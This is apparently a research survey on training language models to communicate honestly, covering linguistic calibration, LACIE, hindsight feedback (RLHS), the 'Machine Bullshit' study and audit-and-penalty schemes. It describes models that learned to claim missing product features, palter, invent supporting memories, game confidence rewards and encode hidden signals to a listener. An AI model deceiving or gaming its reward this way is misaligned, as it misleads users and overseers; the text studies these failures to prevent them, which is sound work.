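Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, applied a proper scoring rule to the listener's belief. Their speaker is a language model that writes a paragraph about a topic. A reader then uses the paragraph to answer a related question, giving a probability to each possible answer, and the model's reward is the log score of that forecast:

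reward = ln(probability the reader gives to the true answer)

A paragraph receives a reward of −0.11 if it leads the reader to assign 90% probability to the true answer, and −3.00 if it leads the reader to assign 5%. The researchers call a model linguistically calibrated for a given reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated.

A speaker can't game this score by giving an answer that is surely wrong and stating zero confidence in it. The score depends on the probability the reader gives to the truth, and a paragraph of obvious nonsense leaves that probability low.

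Training has two steps. The first, summary distillation, teaches the model to express doubt at all. The researchers sampled many paragraphs from Llama 2 7B for the same request. Another language model merged them into one paragraph and gave each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the samples name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the merged paragraph should report roughly those confidences. The researchers then trained the original model to write such paragraphs directly.

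The second step is reinforcement learning on the log score. Asking people for forecasts millions of times would be too expensive, so the researchers trained a substitute reader made of two neural networks. One lists the possible answers found in the paragraph, and the other gives each a probability. Nothing forces those probabilities to add up to 1, so a paragraph that made every listed answer seem certain could have received a perfect score. To prevent this, the researchers penalized totals other than 1.

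On trivia questions, both human and simulated readers made clearly better calibrated forecasts from these paragraphs than from those of a model trained only for factual correctness, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. In tests with simulated readers, the better calibration carried over to science and biomedical questions. Readers were about as well calibrated with a small model as with GPT-4, which knew far more.

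It also carried over to a new task, writing short biographies of 500 people, where the model attached confidences to claims throughout the text. Even the model from the first training step made fewer false claims there than the one trained for factual correctness, which Band and colleagues attribute to its less precise claims. Such claims are easier to get right but may tell the reader less.

### Learning which answers a listener will accept

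LACIE, short for listener-aware calibration for implicit and explicit confidence, trains a model on a simpler decision by the listener. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, sampled ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second language model played the listener and decided from the wording whether to accept each answer. The researchers told it to ignore what it already knew. It found this difficult, so they also deleted the answer itself from the text, leaving only the surrounding phrases and details. They then ranked the four possible results:

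1. a right answer that the listener accepts, tied with a wrong answer that it rejects
2. a right answer that it rejects
3. a wrong answer that it accepts

Training made higher-ranked answers more likely and lower-ranked ones less likely. The table compares the original Mistral-7B model with versions trained on correctness alone or with LACIE. The first row gives the chance that the simulated listener finds a random right answer more acceptable than a random wrong one, with 0.5 being equivalent to guessing. The last two rows show results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. None of the versions had trained on these questions.

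| Measure | Original | Correctness only | LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers sound better than wrong ones | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Listener's calibration error | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Replies with no answer | 0.8% | 8.9% | 25.3% |
| Truthfulness on TruthfulQA | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Informativeness on TruthfulQA | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

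The effect also appeared with human listeners. Five annotators judged answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the LACIE version, but about as many right answers from each (31 and 30). The sample is small, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The ranking led the model to reply without an answer more often. A rejected wrong answer ranks as high as an accepted right one, so a model with low confidence that it can give a convincing right answer does just as well by sounding unsure of a wrong one. This resembles the gaming that Tan and colleagues found with badly chosen confidence rewards, but it seems to have done little harm here. Accuracy on the questions the model did answer stayed about the same, and it mostly declined questions that the original model got wrong. The model learned to refuse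 even though its training examples contained no refusals. Larger chat models trained the same way refused much less often, in under 10% of cases.

LACIE also shares a weakness with the imposter game. Before LACIE training, models sometimes supported an answer with an invented memory, such as having seen the film in a cinema. If the answer is right and the invented memory persuades the listener to accept it, that reply gets the top rank. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that the trained model gave more details and took a more authoritative tone when it was right, but the ranking doesn't require those details to be true.

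### Dependence on the simulated listener

All these methods train the speaker for a particular listener, and real listeners may react differently. Suppose the simulated employer discounts everything it reads, treating a stated 90% as 70%. A professor who believes 70% will then learn to write 90%, and a real employer who takes the number literally will be too confident. If the simulated employer is too trusting instead, the professor learns to understate, which is usually safer. A slightly gullible listener is therefore the better choice for training when the designer fears exaggeration more than excessive caution.

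A listener that is accurate on average can still miss differences between readers. If half of an audience takes "probably" to mean 60% and the other half takes it to mean 80%, no use of the word is right for everyone. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents each confidence phrase by the range of probabilities that different readers might take from it. The method rewrites a model's finished answer so that the wording fits a calibrated confidence, and it needs no reward training. The paper reports calibration improvements of up to 58% on three sets of questions.

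The speaker can also learn to exploit quirks of the listener. In the MONA loan experiment, the rewriter used tone to signal nationality to a frozen decision-maker. A speaker rewarded for accuracy could develop a similar code, which would give the simulated listener correct beliefs without informing people. Band and colleagues guard against this by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier writing and by testing the result on people. The human tests are the stronger safeguard, since the penalty only limits how far such a code can develop.

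Small choices in the reward matter as well. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) describes models that look at two images, reason about which one people would prefer, and give an answer. A frozen listener reads the reasoning without the final answer and gives its own probability for the correct image. The reward is

format check + 0.5 × correctness + 0.5 × max(0, listener's probability for the correct image − 0.5)

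The listener term improved accuracy, including on unfamiliar data. But the term never falls below zero, so reasoning that convinces the listener of the wrong image scores no lower than reasoning that leaves it undecided. That may be acceptable for a model with no incentive to mislead. The professor needs negative rewards too, because in the letter game the penalty for lying accounts for two thirds of the difference in reward between honesty and lying about a weak student.

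### Dependence on known answers

Each of these rewards requires access to the truth during training. The game program records who the imposter is, trivia collections come with answers, and the house seller's instructions list the features of the house. The speaker doesn't need the answers after training, and the results on unfamiliar questions suggest that some of what it learns carries over. But the reward moves listeners towards whatever the answer key contains, so if the key contains a popular misconception, the speaker gets more reward for spreading it.

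These speakers also had little to gain from lying. The trivia models got nothing for being believed when they were wrong, and the crewmates benefited when their listeners were right. The imposters did stand to gain from deceiving their listeners, but their training rewarded them for it. So none of the experiments tests the professor's situation, where an accuracy reward has to outweigh a gain from false belief. The weight of 1 follows from the payoffs, but we don't know whether a learning agent would settle on honesty at that weight, or at 2 or 5.

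When the truth emerges only later, a designer can record the listener's belief when the message arrives and reward the speaker once the outcome is known. This is only partly possible with recommendation letters, because an employer rarely finds out how good the students it rejected would have been.

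## Collecting feedback after the consequences are known

An accuracy reward requires someone who knows the truth. Many listeners don't know it, but they can judge how well things went after they acted on a message. Developers already train chatbots on people's judgments, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. But people usually give this feedback during the conversation or as soon as it ends, before the advice has had any consequences.

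Listeners who rate a message before its consequences are known can rate only what they expect. In the letter game, a trusting employer who has just read a letter of praise expects a profit of 1, whether the student is strong or weak. A professor rewarded with such ratings would learn to praise every student, even if the professor gained nothing from hires. If the employer waits to rate the letter until the student has worked for a few months, praise earns a rating of 1 for a strong student and −1 for a weak one.

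Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which collects ratings in hindsight. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad ones raises ethical problems, so their method simulates the outcome and shows it to the evaluator before asking for a rating.

### A shop assistant who hides a missing feature

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only one in the shop lacks it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, buying an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without one 0. Before the purchase, the customer rates the assistant by the value they expect to get, and afterwards by the value they got. If the assistant praises the picture without mentioning the resolution, the customer guesses there is a 60% chance that the television has 8K, so buying it seems worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

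| Assistant's reply | Customer's choice | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the television has 8K | Buys | 1 | −1 |
| Praises the picture and leaves out the resolution | Buys | 0.2 | −1 |
| Admits that it lacks 8K | Leaves | 0 | 0 |

The lie gets the highest early rating and the admission gets the lowest. In the late rating, the admission comes first, and the lie and the omission tie because both led to the same bad purchase. The shop doesn't have to decide whether praising the picture was a false statement, as it would if it fined its assistants for false reports.

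Hindsight feedback doesn't reward honesty for its own sake, though. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance of 8K, and the customer will buy whether it says so or claims certainty. As with payments tied to the employer's profit, the assistant has no reason to report the 70% unless customers resent the exaggeration itself.

In the letter game, the late rating equals the employer's profit, so the weights needed to offset the professor's gain from a hire are the same as before, starting at 1 for a student the professor knows is weak. Late ratings also require the employer to hire someone. At the uninformative equilibrium the employer hires no one, so there are no outcomes to rate and the professor can't learn from late ratings.

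### What the message can influence

Let s be the state of the world, a the listener's action, and U(s, a) what that action is worth to the listener in that state. In simplified form, the two ratings are

immediate rating = average of U(s, a) over the states the listener believes in

hindsight rating = average of U(s, a) over the states that occur, or that a simulator produces

The speaker's message can change the action a in both formulas, but it can change the states only in the first. When the rating is given in hindsight, a message can raise it only by leading the listener to a better action. In the causal diagrams used for path-specific objectives, rating in hindsight removes the path through the listener's expectations but keeps the path through its decision. The speaker therefore still has an incentive to be informative, which it lost when the designer removed the path through the decision.

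The argument holds with a simulator only if the simulated states don't depend on the message. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt to ensure this.

They also prove that the error from rating too early shrinks as the wait grows. If later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, and the reward at each step can vary by at most R, then rating after N steps misstates the difference between two speaker policies by at most

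γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 2, the limit is 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. The limit covers only consequences that arrive after the rating, and it assumes the evaluator correctly judges everything that has happened up to that point. It does not cover harm from a wrong simulator.

### Training in a simulated shop

The main experiments used a shop much like the one above. A simulated customer chose among three products and had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. Each product had a price and eight features. The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask the assistant. The assistant's information sometimes left a feature unspecified. The assistants were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer.

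To produce each training example, the customer talked to the assistants of two shops and decided what to buy, if anything. Then it chose the shop whose service it preferred. The researchers varied what it learned before this last step:

- With immediate feedback, it saw only the conversations.
- With partial hindsight, it also learned about the outcome of its purchase, such as whether the television had 8K.
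- With oracle hindsight, it received the full set of outcome information.

They collected 11,000 comparisons for each assistant and tested the results on 1,200 further scenarios. They trained with two common algorithms. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the assistant on the stored comparisons. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a reward model to predict the customer's preferences, then has the assistant generate new replies and trains it to favour those the reward model scores highly.

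The table gives results for Llama-2-7B from the first version of the paper, where Liang and colleagues reported all three kinds of feedback. Ratings run from −1 to 1. Real utility is 0 for no purchase and −1 for an unsuitable product. A suitable product scores 1, or less if price matters to the customer and a cheaper suitable product is available.

| Feedback in training | DPO: rating | DPO: real utility | PPO: rating | PPO: real utility |
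|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Customers of the assistants trained on immediate feedback were nearly always delighted, but on average they would have done better buying nothing. Their average utility was −0.71, and since the worst possible utility is −1, at least 71% of them bought an unsuitable product. Hindsight made the average positive, and most of the improvement came from partial hindsight. The averages stayed well below 1, partly because in some scenarios no product meets the requirement.

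It isn't clear how much the simulator had to predict in these runs. In the first version of the paper, the system gives the customer the ground truth about the purchase. In the later version, a world model (a model that predicts the consequences of actions) simulates the outcome. Both versions report the same figures for partial hindsight.

### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used each version. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, received replies the models had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether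 to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly the same for both assistants, although one gave much worse advice. Liang and colleagues also report that the share of hallucinated answers fell from 80% to zero across the ten scenarios. The differences in the table are far too large to be chance variation among participants, but ten scenarios with prepared replies are a small sample of what the models might say. The participants also had no real money at stake in the purchase.

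All the training feedback came from the simulated customer, and people took part only in testing. In a separate check with 30 people per scenario, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the human majority in all ten scenarios, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time.

The later version of the paper adds simulated restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. It also tests the models trained on shopping on general benchmarks. On one set of hallucination tests, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.43, and the version trained on hindsight feedback 0.50. The gain is modest, but any gain from training on shopping alone is somewhat surprising.

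### Does the model still know the truth?

An assistant that makes false claims might have become confused about the products, or it might know the facts and not report them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Machine Bullshit*, using models from the earlier work that were trained on immediate feedback. For the cheapest product in each scenario, they varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

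| Assistant's information | Claims the feature, before training | Claims the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the facts and treated the probability a model gave to a statement as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. A score near 1 means the claims have little to do with the beliefs, which fits the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth, the source of the index's name. An honest speaker and a consistent liar both score near 0, but the correlation is positive for the honest speaker and negative for the liar.

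Training on immediate feedback raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. This is predictable when the reward depends on expectations and not on the facts.

They also studied paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, such as describing a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risk. Paltering in a reply was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's utility before training and 0.89 after, a larger drop than for unsupported claims. The labels are rough because an automated judge assigned them, and human raters often disagreed about how to label replies. The results strengthen the case against immediate feedback but don't test whether feedback given in hindsight removes the model's indifference to the truth.

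### Outcomes that listeners can see and trace

Real hindsight requires the outcome to arrive while the designer can still use it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) makes the general case that one-shot ratings can mislead when consequences are delayed, and calls for judgments collected over time. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), current training still relies heavily on real-time judgments of single replies.

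The user's next message is one quick source of real feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that shows the model this message and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its earlier reply. Training then discourages the words that became less likely. If someone asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and complains, the complaint is enough to correct the model. But the next message can't include what the user learns after the conversation ends, as when the buyer of the television finds out about the resolution at home.

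The listener also has to recognise a bad outcome. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with chatbots, including cases where users acted on false beliefs that the chatbot had endorsed, some by ending relationships or moving house. Most of these users still held the belief afterwards and didn't express regret, so a late rating from them would probably have been good. Users who had sent personal messages drafted by the chatbot sometimes did regret it, and told the chatbot that the words weren't really theirs. The study could detect only regret that users mentioned in the same conversation. Still, the contrast suggests that later feedback corrects an adviser only when the advice hasn't also changed how the listener interprets what happened.

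Partial hindsight may still leave out information needed to judge an assistant's advice. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had two such models, at $950 and $770, and a third whose description didn't specify the racks. The assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model qualified, and the customer bought it. Partial hindsight would have confirmed that this model had the right racks without revealing the cheaper model that also did. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure case and warn that partial hindsight might still encourage an assistant to conceal prices.

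Finally, the outcome has to depend on what the message was about. Suppose strong students succeed in the job 80% of the time and weak ones 20%, and the employer gives a rating of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Hiring a weak student then earns an average rating of −0.6 instead of −1, so the weight needed to cancel the professor's gain rises from 1 to 1.67. If the success rates are 60% and 40%, the weight must be 5, and the ratings are also noisier. Longer chains of events are harder to handle, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not capture them.

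### When the simulated outcome is wrong

A simulator avoids the wait, but its mistakes become part of the reward. Suppose the television lacks 8K, and the simulator reports that it has 8K with probability e. A lie that sells the television then gets an average rating of

e × 1 + (1 − e) × (−1) = 2e − 1

while admitting the truth gets 0. The lie pays only if e is above one half, so a simulator that errs at random a fifth of the time still gives the lie −0.6. Systematic errors are worse. If the simulator credits every television of one brand with 8K, then e is 1 for that brand, and the assistant learns to make false claims about it.

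Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to manipulate the simulator's errors, because those errors don't depend on what the assistant says. That seems right, but an assistant can still benefit from a fixed error. And if the simulator's prompt does include the conversation, a confident claim of 8K might increase e, which would bring back the incentive to manipulate.

They tested a weaker simulator by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, which simulated outcomes less accurately. With PPO, real utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. Moderate simulation errors therefore seem tolerable, at least when the outcome is as simple as whether a product has a feature.

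How developers train the simulator also affects how accurately it predicts outcomes. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) took a language model that predicted outcomes accurately and trained it further on pairwise comparisons from a truthful judge. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occur, while training on the outcomes themselves moved at most 1.4 points. RLHS also trains the speaker on pairwise comparisons, so a designer who uses one model as both speaker and simulator should probably keep a frozen copy as the simulator.

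Misreading real outcomes can do similar damage. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model learned on the job from simulated users by training on attempts that seemed successful from the users' reactions. Some users thanked the model for its effort when they gave up. In three of five runs, the model misclassified one to three of these failures as successes on the first night. Its exam scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, and at least 96% of its training data in those runs came from failed attempts. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the average of 62 when the model trained with the true outcomes. Waiting for five lessons before each round of training and giving every lesson equal weight made collapse less common, but two of five runs still failed.

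## Random audits and penalties for false reports

Hindsight feedback needs someone to follow up each piece of advice. A designer who can't do that can instead check, or audit, a few reports at random and penalise the speaker for any that are false. To audit a recommendation letter, the designer examines the student, perhaps with a test, so audits also work for students the employer rejected.

An audit can find a report false only if the report has a fixed meaning. Invented symbols don't have one, so the designer must announce a meaning in advance, for example that signal 1 means "this student is strong".

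### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the employer trusts the letters. A professor who praises a weak student gains 1 from the hire, and expects to lose the penalty multiplied by the chance of an audit. Lying stops paying when

audit probability × penalty ≥ gain from lying

If the designer audits one letter in ten, the penalty must be at least 10. At exactly 10, the professor is indifferent between lying and honesty, so the designer would want a somewhat higher penalty. If a failed audit also cancels the hire, the professor's expected gain from lying is 0.9 − 0.1 × penalty, and the minimum penalty falls to 9.

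A penalty that is too small doesn't help the employer at all. Suppose the expected penalty is 0.5 instead of 1. In one equilibrium, the professor praises every strong student and half of the weak ones, and the employer hires half of the students who get praise. The professor's expected gain from praising a weak student is then 0.5, the same as the expected penalty, so the professor has no reason to change. A praised student is equally likely to be strong or weak, so the employer has no reason to change either and averages 0, as it would without letters. The employer's average payoff reaches 1/3 only when the expected penalty is large enough to stop all lying.

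Audits can also restart communication after it has collapsed. When the employer hires nobody, praising a weak student gains the professor nothing and still risks the penalty, so the professor learns to praise fewer weak students. Once strong students are more than twice as likely as weak ones to be praised, the employer gains by hiring those who are praised.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Real checks miss some false letters and flag some true ones. Suppose an audit catches 90% of false letters and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. Lying now raises the chance of a penalty only by the difference between these rates, so the condition becomes

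audit probability × (detection rate − false alarm rate) × penalty ≥ gain from lying

If one letter in ten is audited, the penalty must be 1/(0.1 × 0.8) = 12.5. An honest professor then loses an average of 0.1 × 0.1 × 12.5 = 0.125 per letter, out of the 1/3 per student that honest letters earn.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Penalty needed when auditing 1 in 10 | Honest professor's average loss per letter |
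|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 12.5 | 0.125 |
| 70% | 10% | 16.7 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 30% | 16.7 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 40% | 50 | 2.00 |

The middle rows need the same penalty, but an honest professor loses three times as much from false alarms as from the same number of missed lies. In the last two rows, the professor would do better to write no letters. Auditing less often doesn't reduce this loss, because the penalty has to rise in proportion. The designer can offset the loss by paying a flat fee per letter equal to the average loss, without changing the incentive to be honest.

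Auditing only praise is more efficient still. The professor never gains by calling a strong student weak, so auditing negative letters deters nothing, and false alarms in those audits penalise an honest professor. With audits of praise alone, the penalty can fall to 11.1, the honest professor's loss falls to 0.037 per student, and the designer carries out a third as many audits.

### When the professor is unsure

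A professor who relies on an exam will sometimes praise a weak student by mistake, and an audit can't distinguish that from a lie. If the professor thinks a student has chance q of being strong, and perfect audits cover only praise, then praise is worth

1 − (1 − q) × expected penalty

where the expected penalty is the audit probability times the penalty. At an expected penalty of 1, which is enough for a professor who knows the truth, this value is q. It is positive for any student with some chance of being strong, so the professor praises them all. At 2, it becomes 2q − 1, which is exactly the employer's expected profit from hiring the student, so the professor praises only the students worth hiring. At 10, the professor praises only students it is at least 90% sure about, and many good candidates lose their recommendation. An excessive penalty therefore has a cost even if no audit ever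 makes an error.

It again matters that the audits cover only praise. If the designer penalised both kinds of false letter, the two letters for a student with nearly even odds would be about equally likely to be false, and the penalties would nearly cancel. Deterring praise for a student with a 49% chance would then take an expected penalty of 50, the same weight that the accuracy reward needed.

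### Rare checks with large fines

Since only the product of audit probability and penalty matters in the basic condition, a designer could audit one letter in a thousand and set the penalty for a false one at 1,000. Becker (1968) made this argument about crime. In his model, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Catching offenders takes police and court time, whereas a fine only moves money between people. If offenders care only about their average gain, society therefore does best to make the probability of conviction tiny and the fine enormous. The argument is even stronger for people who dislike risk.

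Replacing frequent audits with larger penalties fails for people who like risk, because they respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in which the probability usually had the larger effect, and concludes that the offenders were probably risk-seeking. He also mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high. False alarms are a good reason to refuse, since they lead to honest people being punished. With a checker that is right 90% of the time and one audit per thousand letters, the penalty is 1,250, and an honest professor would pay it on average once in every 10,000 letters.

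Often the penalty can't be that large, because the professor may not have the money or may quit. Lost business can also serve as a penalty, as it does in the online market in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007), but that penalty can't exceed the value of future sales. When the penalty is capped, the designer can satisfy the condition only by auditing more.

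| Largest possible penalty | Share of letters to audit, perfect checker | Share of letters to audit, 90% detection and 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1.25 | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | Not possible |

The designer, here the employer, must also commit to the audit schedule. Once audits have made the professor honest, each further audit costs money and finds nothing, so the employer will be tempted to skip them. If the professor notices that audits have stopped, the lying can start again.

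### Choosing which reports to check

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analyzes when to audit if every audit costs money. One party has an uncertain income that only it can see, and the other can learn the amount only if someone pays for an audit. The two agree in advance on what the first party will pay and when an audit will happen. Without an audit, the payment can't depend on the income, because the first party would report whichever income let it pay least. The best contract without randomness resembles a loan, in which the first party owes a fixed amount and is audited only when it reports an income too low to pay it.

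Townsend then shows that random audits can do better. Suppose a borrower earns 10 and owes 6 in a good year, and earns 4 and owes 3 in a bad one. Falsely claiming a bad year leaves it with 7 instead of 4. If an audit that exposes the lie takes everything, the borrower expects 7 × (1 − audit probability) from lying, so auditing 3/7 (43%) of bad-year claims is enough to deter it. If every such claim were audited, more than half of the audits would be unnecessary. A borrower that dislikes risk can be deterred with fewer audits. If losing everything is unboundedly bad for it, the audit probability can be almost zero, but not exactly zero, because then nothing would deter lying. One way to bind the auditor to the agreed rate is to use a machine that both sides know selects audits at that rate, as Townsend's scheme does.

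*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies checks without fines. Several candidates want one prize, each knows how much the giver would gain by choosing them, and the giver can pay to check a claim. A candidate caught lying loses only the prize. The best rule names one candidate as the favourite and sets a threshold. If every other candidate's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, is below the threshold, the favourite wins without a check. Otherwise, the giver checks the candidate with the highest claimed value minus checking cost, and that candidate wins if the claim is true.

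For example, suppose two professors each recommend a student for the same job. Each student is worth between 0 and 1 to the employer, with all values equally likely, and a check reduces the employer's payoff by 0.08. One student is the favourite and gets the job unchecked whenever the rival's professor claims less than 0.4. At a claim of 0.4, the employer does equally well by hiring the favourite unchecked or by checking the higher claim. On average, the favourite is worth 0.5, and the better of the two students is worth 0.58, or 0.5 after subtracting 0.08 for the check. The employer averages 0.61 under this rule, compared with 0.59 for always checking the higher claim and 0.50 for never checking.

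Neither professor can gain by lying under this rule, provided that checks are perfect. The rival's professor can win only by passing a check, which an exaggerated claim would fail. The favourite's professor either doesn't need to exaggerate or also faces a check. However, the rule tends to favour candidates who are hard to check, so Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that candidates have an incentive to make themselves harder to check. The same rule in an AI system would reward opaque speakers.

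A winner caught lying may not lose the whole prize if the check comes after they have enjoyed part of it. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) studies this case. With many candidates, the best rule shortlists everyone who claims a value above a threshold, adds a fraction of those below it, and picks the winner at random from the shortlist. Including some weaker candidates gives them a reason to be honest. If a caught winner loses only 60% of the prize's value, a false claim is still worth 40% as much as a true one, so honest candidates below the threshold need 40% of the chance that those above it have.

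### Spot checks on graders

In peer grading, students mark each other's essays, and the temptation is to save effort. A student can read an essay carefully or glance at its length and make up a grade. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse a scheme in which a teaching assistant also grades a random share of the essays. On those essays, students earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant. On the rest they get a fixed reward whatever they report. The smallest share that makes careful, honest grading worthwhile satisfies

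share checked × (expected reward with effort − expected reward without effort) = cost of effort

This is the deterrence condition again, with the saved effort as the gain from lying.

For each checked essay, a student gains 1 point if their grade matches the assistant's, and loses 1 point if their grade for one randomly chosen essay matches the assistant's grade for another. The subtraction removes agreement due to luck. Suppose half of the essays are good, and a careful reader agrees with the assistant 80% of the time. A student who reads carefully earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points on average for each checked essay, and one who grades on irrelevant features earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the effort of reading an essay carefully is as unwelcome to a student as losing 0.03 points, the assistant must check at least one essay in ten.

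The next section covers methods that also reward students for agreeing with each other. Gao and colleagues prove that every such method they considered needs at least as many checks as the simple scheme to make honesty the best outcome for the whole group. Students can agree by all grading on essay length, and the checks then have to outweigh the appeal of that shortcut. Under the simple scheme, a student's reward doesn't depend on what other students do.

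The result is a theorem about rational students, but the researchers also say that such a system worked well in their earlier study, which covered three years of a large class. Their analysis fixes the chance of a check in advance, and they suggest that letting it depend on the grade might save more. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) takes up that idea, which in the letter game corresponds to auditing only praise.

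### Honesty payments among competitors

Companies that compete for customers may still want to train a shared model, because each can learn from the others' data. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where each company gains both from having a good model and from its rivals having bad ones. In the simplest version, every company sends its estimate of some average to a server, which sends back the mean of all the estimates.

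If one of three companies adds 3 to its estimate, the mean shifts by 1. That company knows to subtract 1 from the mean it gets back, but its rivals don't. Adding noise therefore harms only the rivals, and when all companies reason this way, the shared estimate becomes useless.

Dorner and colleagues add payments that penalise companies whose messages look manipulated when compared with the others'. No one checks the messages against the truth, so these aren't audits in the strict sense. The payments cancel out on average when everyone is honest, so a company doesn't lose by joining. For the simple averaging task, the server can instead send noisier results to companies whose messages look suspicious. The researchers prove that their methods make the results nearly as accurate as they would be under full cooperation. They also report that the payments can make honesty worthwhile when companies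 train more complex models on two standard datasets, FeMNIST (handwritten characters) and Twitter.

### Speakers that learn by trial and error

None of the work above trained a speaker to communicate under random audits, so it doesn't show whether such a speaker would become honest. A simple reinforcement learner finds out about the fine for a false report only by incurring it, whereas a person can read that the fine is 1,000 and decide not to risk it. In theory, the learner is the kind of offender for whom Becker recommends rare checks and huge fines, because it maximises average reward. In practice, it first has to estimate that average from experience.

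The table shows how hard that is when the penalty is twice the minimum, so that the professor loses an average of 1 per false letter. The third column gives the number of false letters needed before the average loss is two standard errors from zero, a common threshold for distinguishing an effect from chance.

| Audit probability | Penalty | False letters needed | Audits among them | Chance that the first 100 false letters escape audit |
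|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 16 | 8 | Almost 0 |
| 1/10 | 20 | 144 | 14 | 0.003% |
| 1/100 | 200 | 1,584 | 16 | 37% |
| 1/1,000 | 2,000 | 15,984 | 16 | 90% |

Rarer audits save very little during training, because the professor still has to be caught about as many times, and they mostly add false letters between catches. Each undetected lie also earns a reward of 1, so training makes lying more likely until the first audit. With the settings in the bottom row, a short training run could easily end before then. If an audit does catch a lie, the penalty of 2,000 may change the network so much in a single update that it disrupts unrelated behaviour.

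Developers often protect training from such shocks by clipping rewards, which means replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. This can remove the deterrent without anyone noticing. Suppose the range is −1 to 1, the penalty is 10, and the designer audits one letter in ten. An audited lie should earn 1 − 10 = −9, but the learner receives −1. Lying then averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and it stays profitable however large the penalty is, unless the designer audits at least half of the letters. Dividing all rewards by 10 instead avoids this, because it keeps them in range without changing their proportions.

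If training runs in a simulator that records every student's quality, the designer can remove the randomness by applying the average penalty to every false letter. With one audit in ten and a penalty of 20, the professor loses 2 for each false letter. The incentive is the same as with random audits, and the professor can learn it from a few letters. The designer can then keep the random audits for real letters, where checking takes a lot of work.

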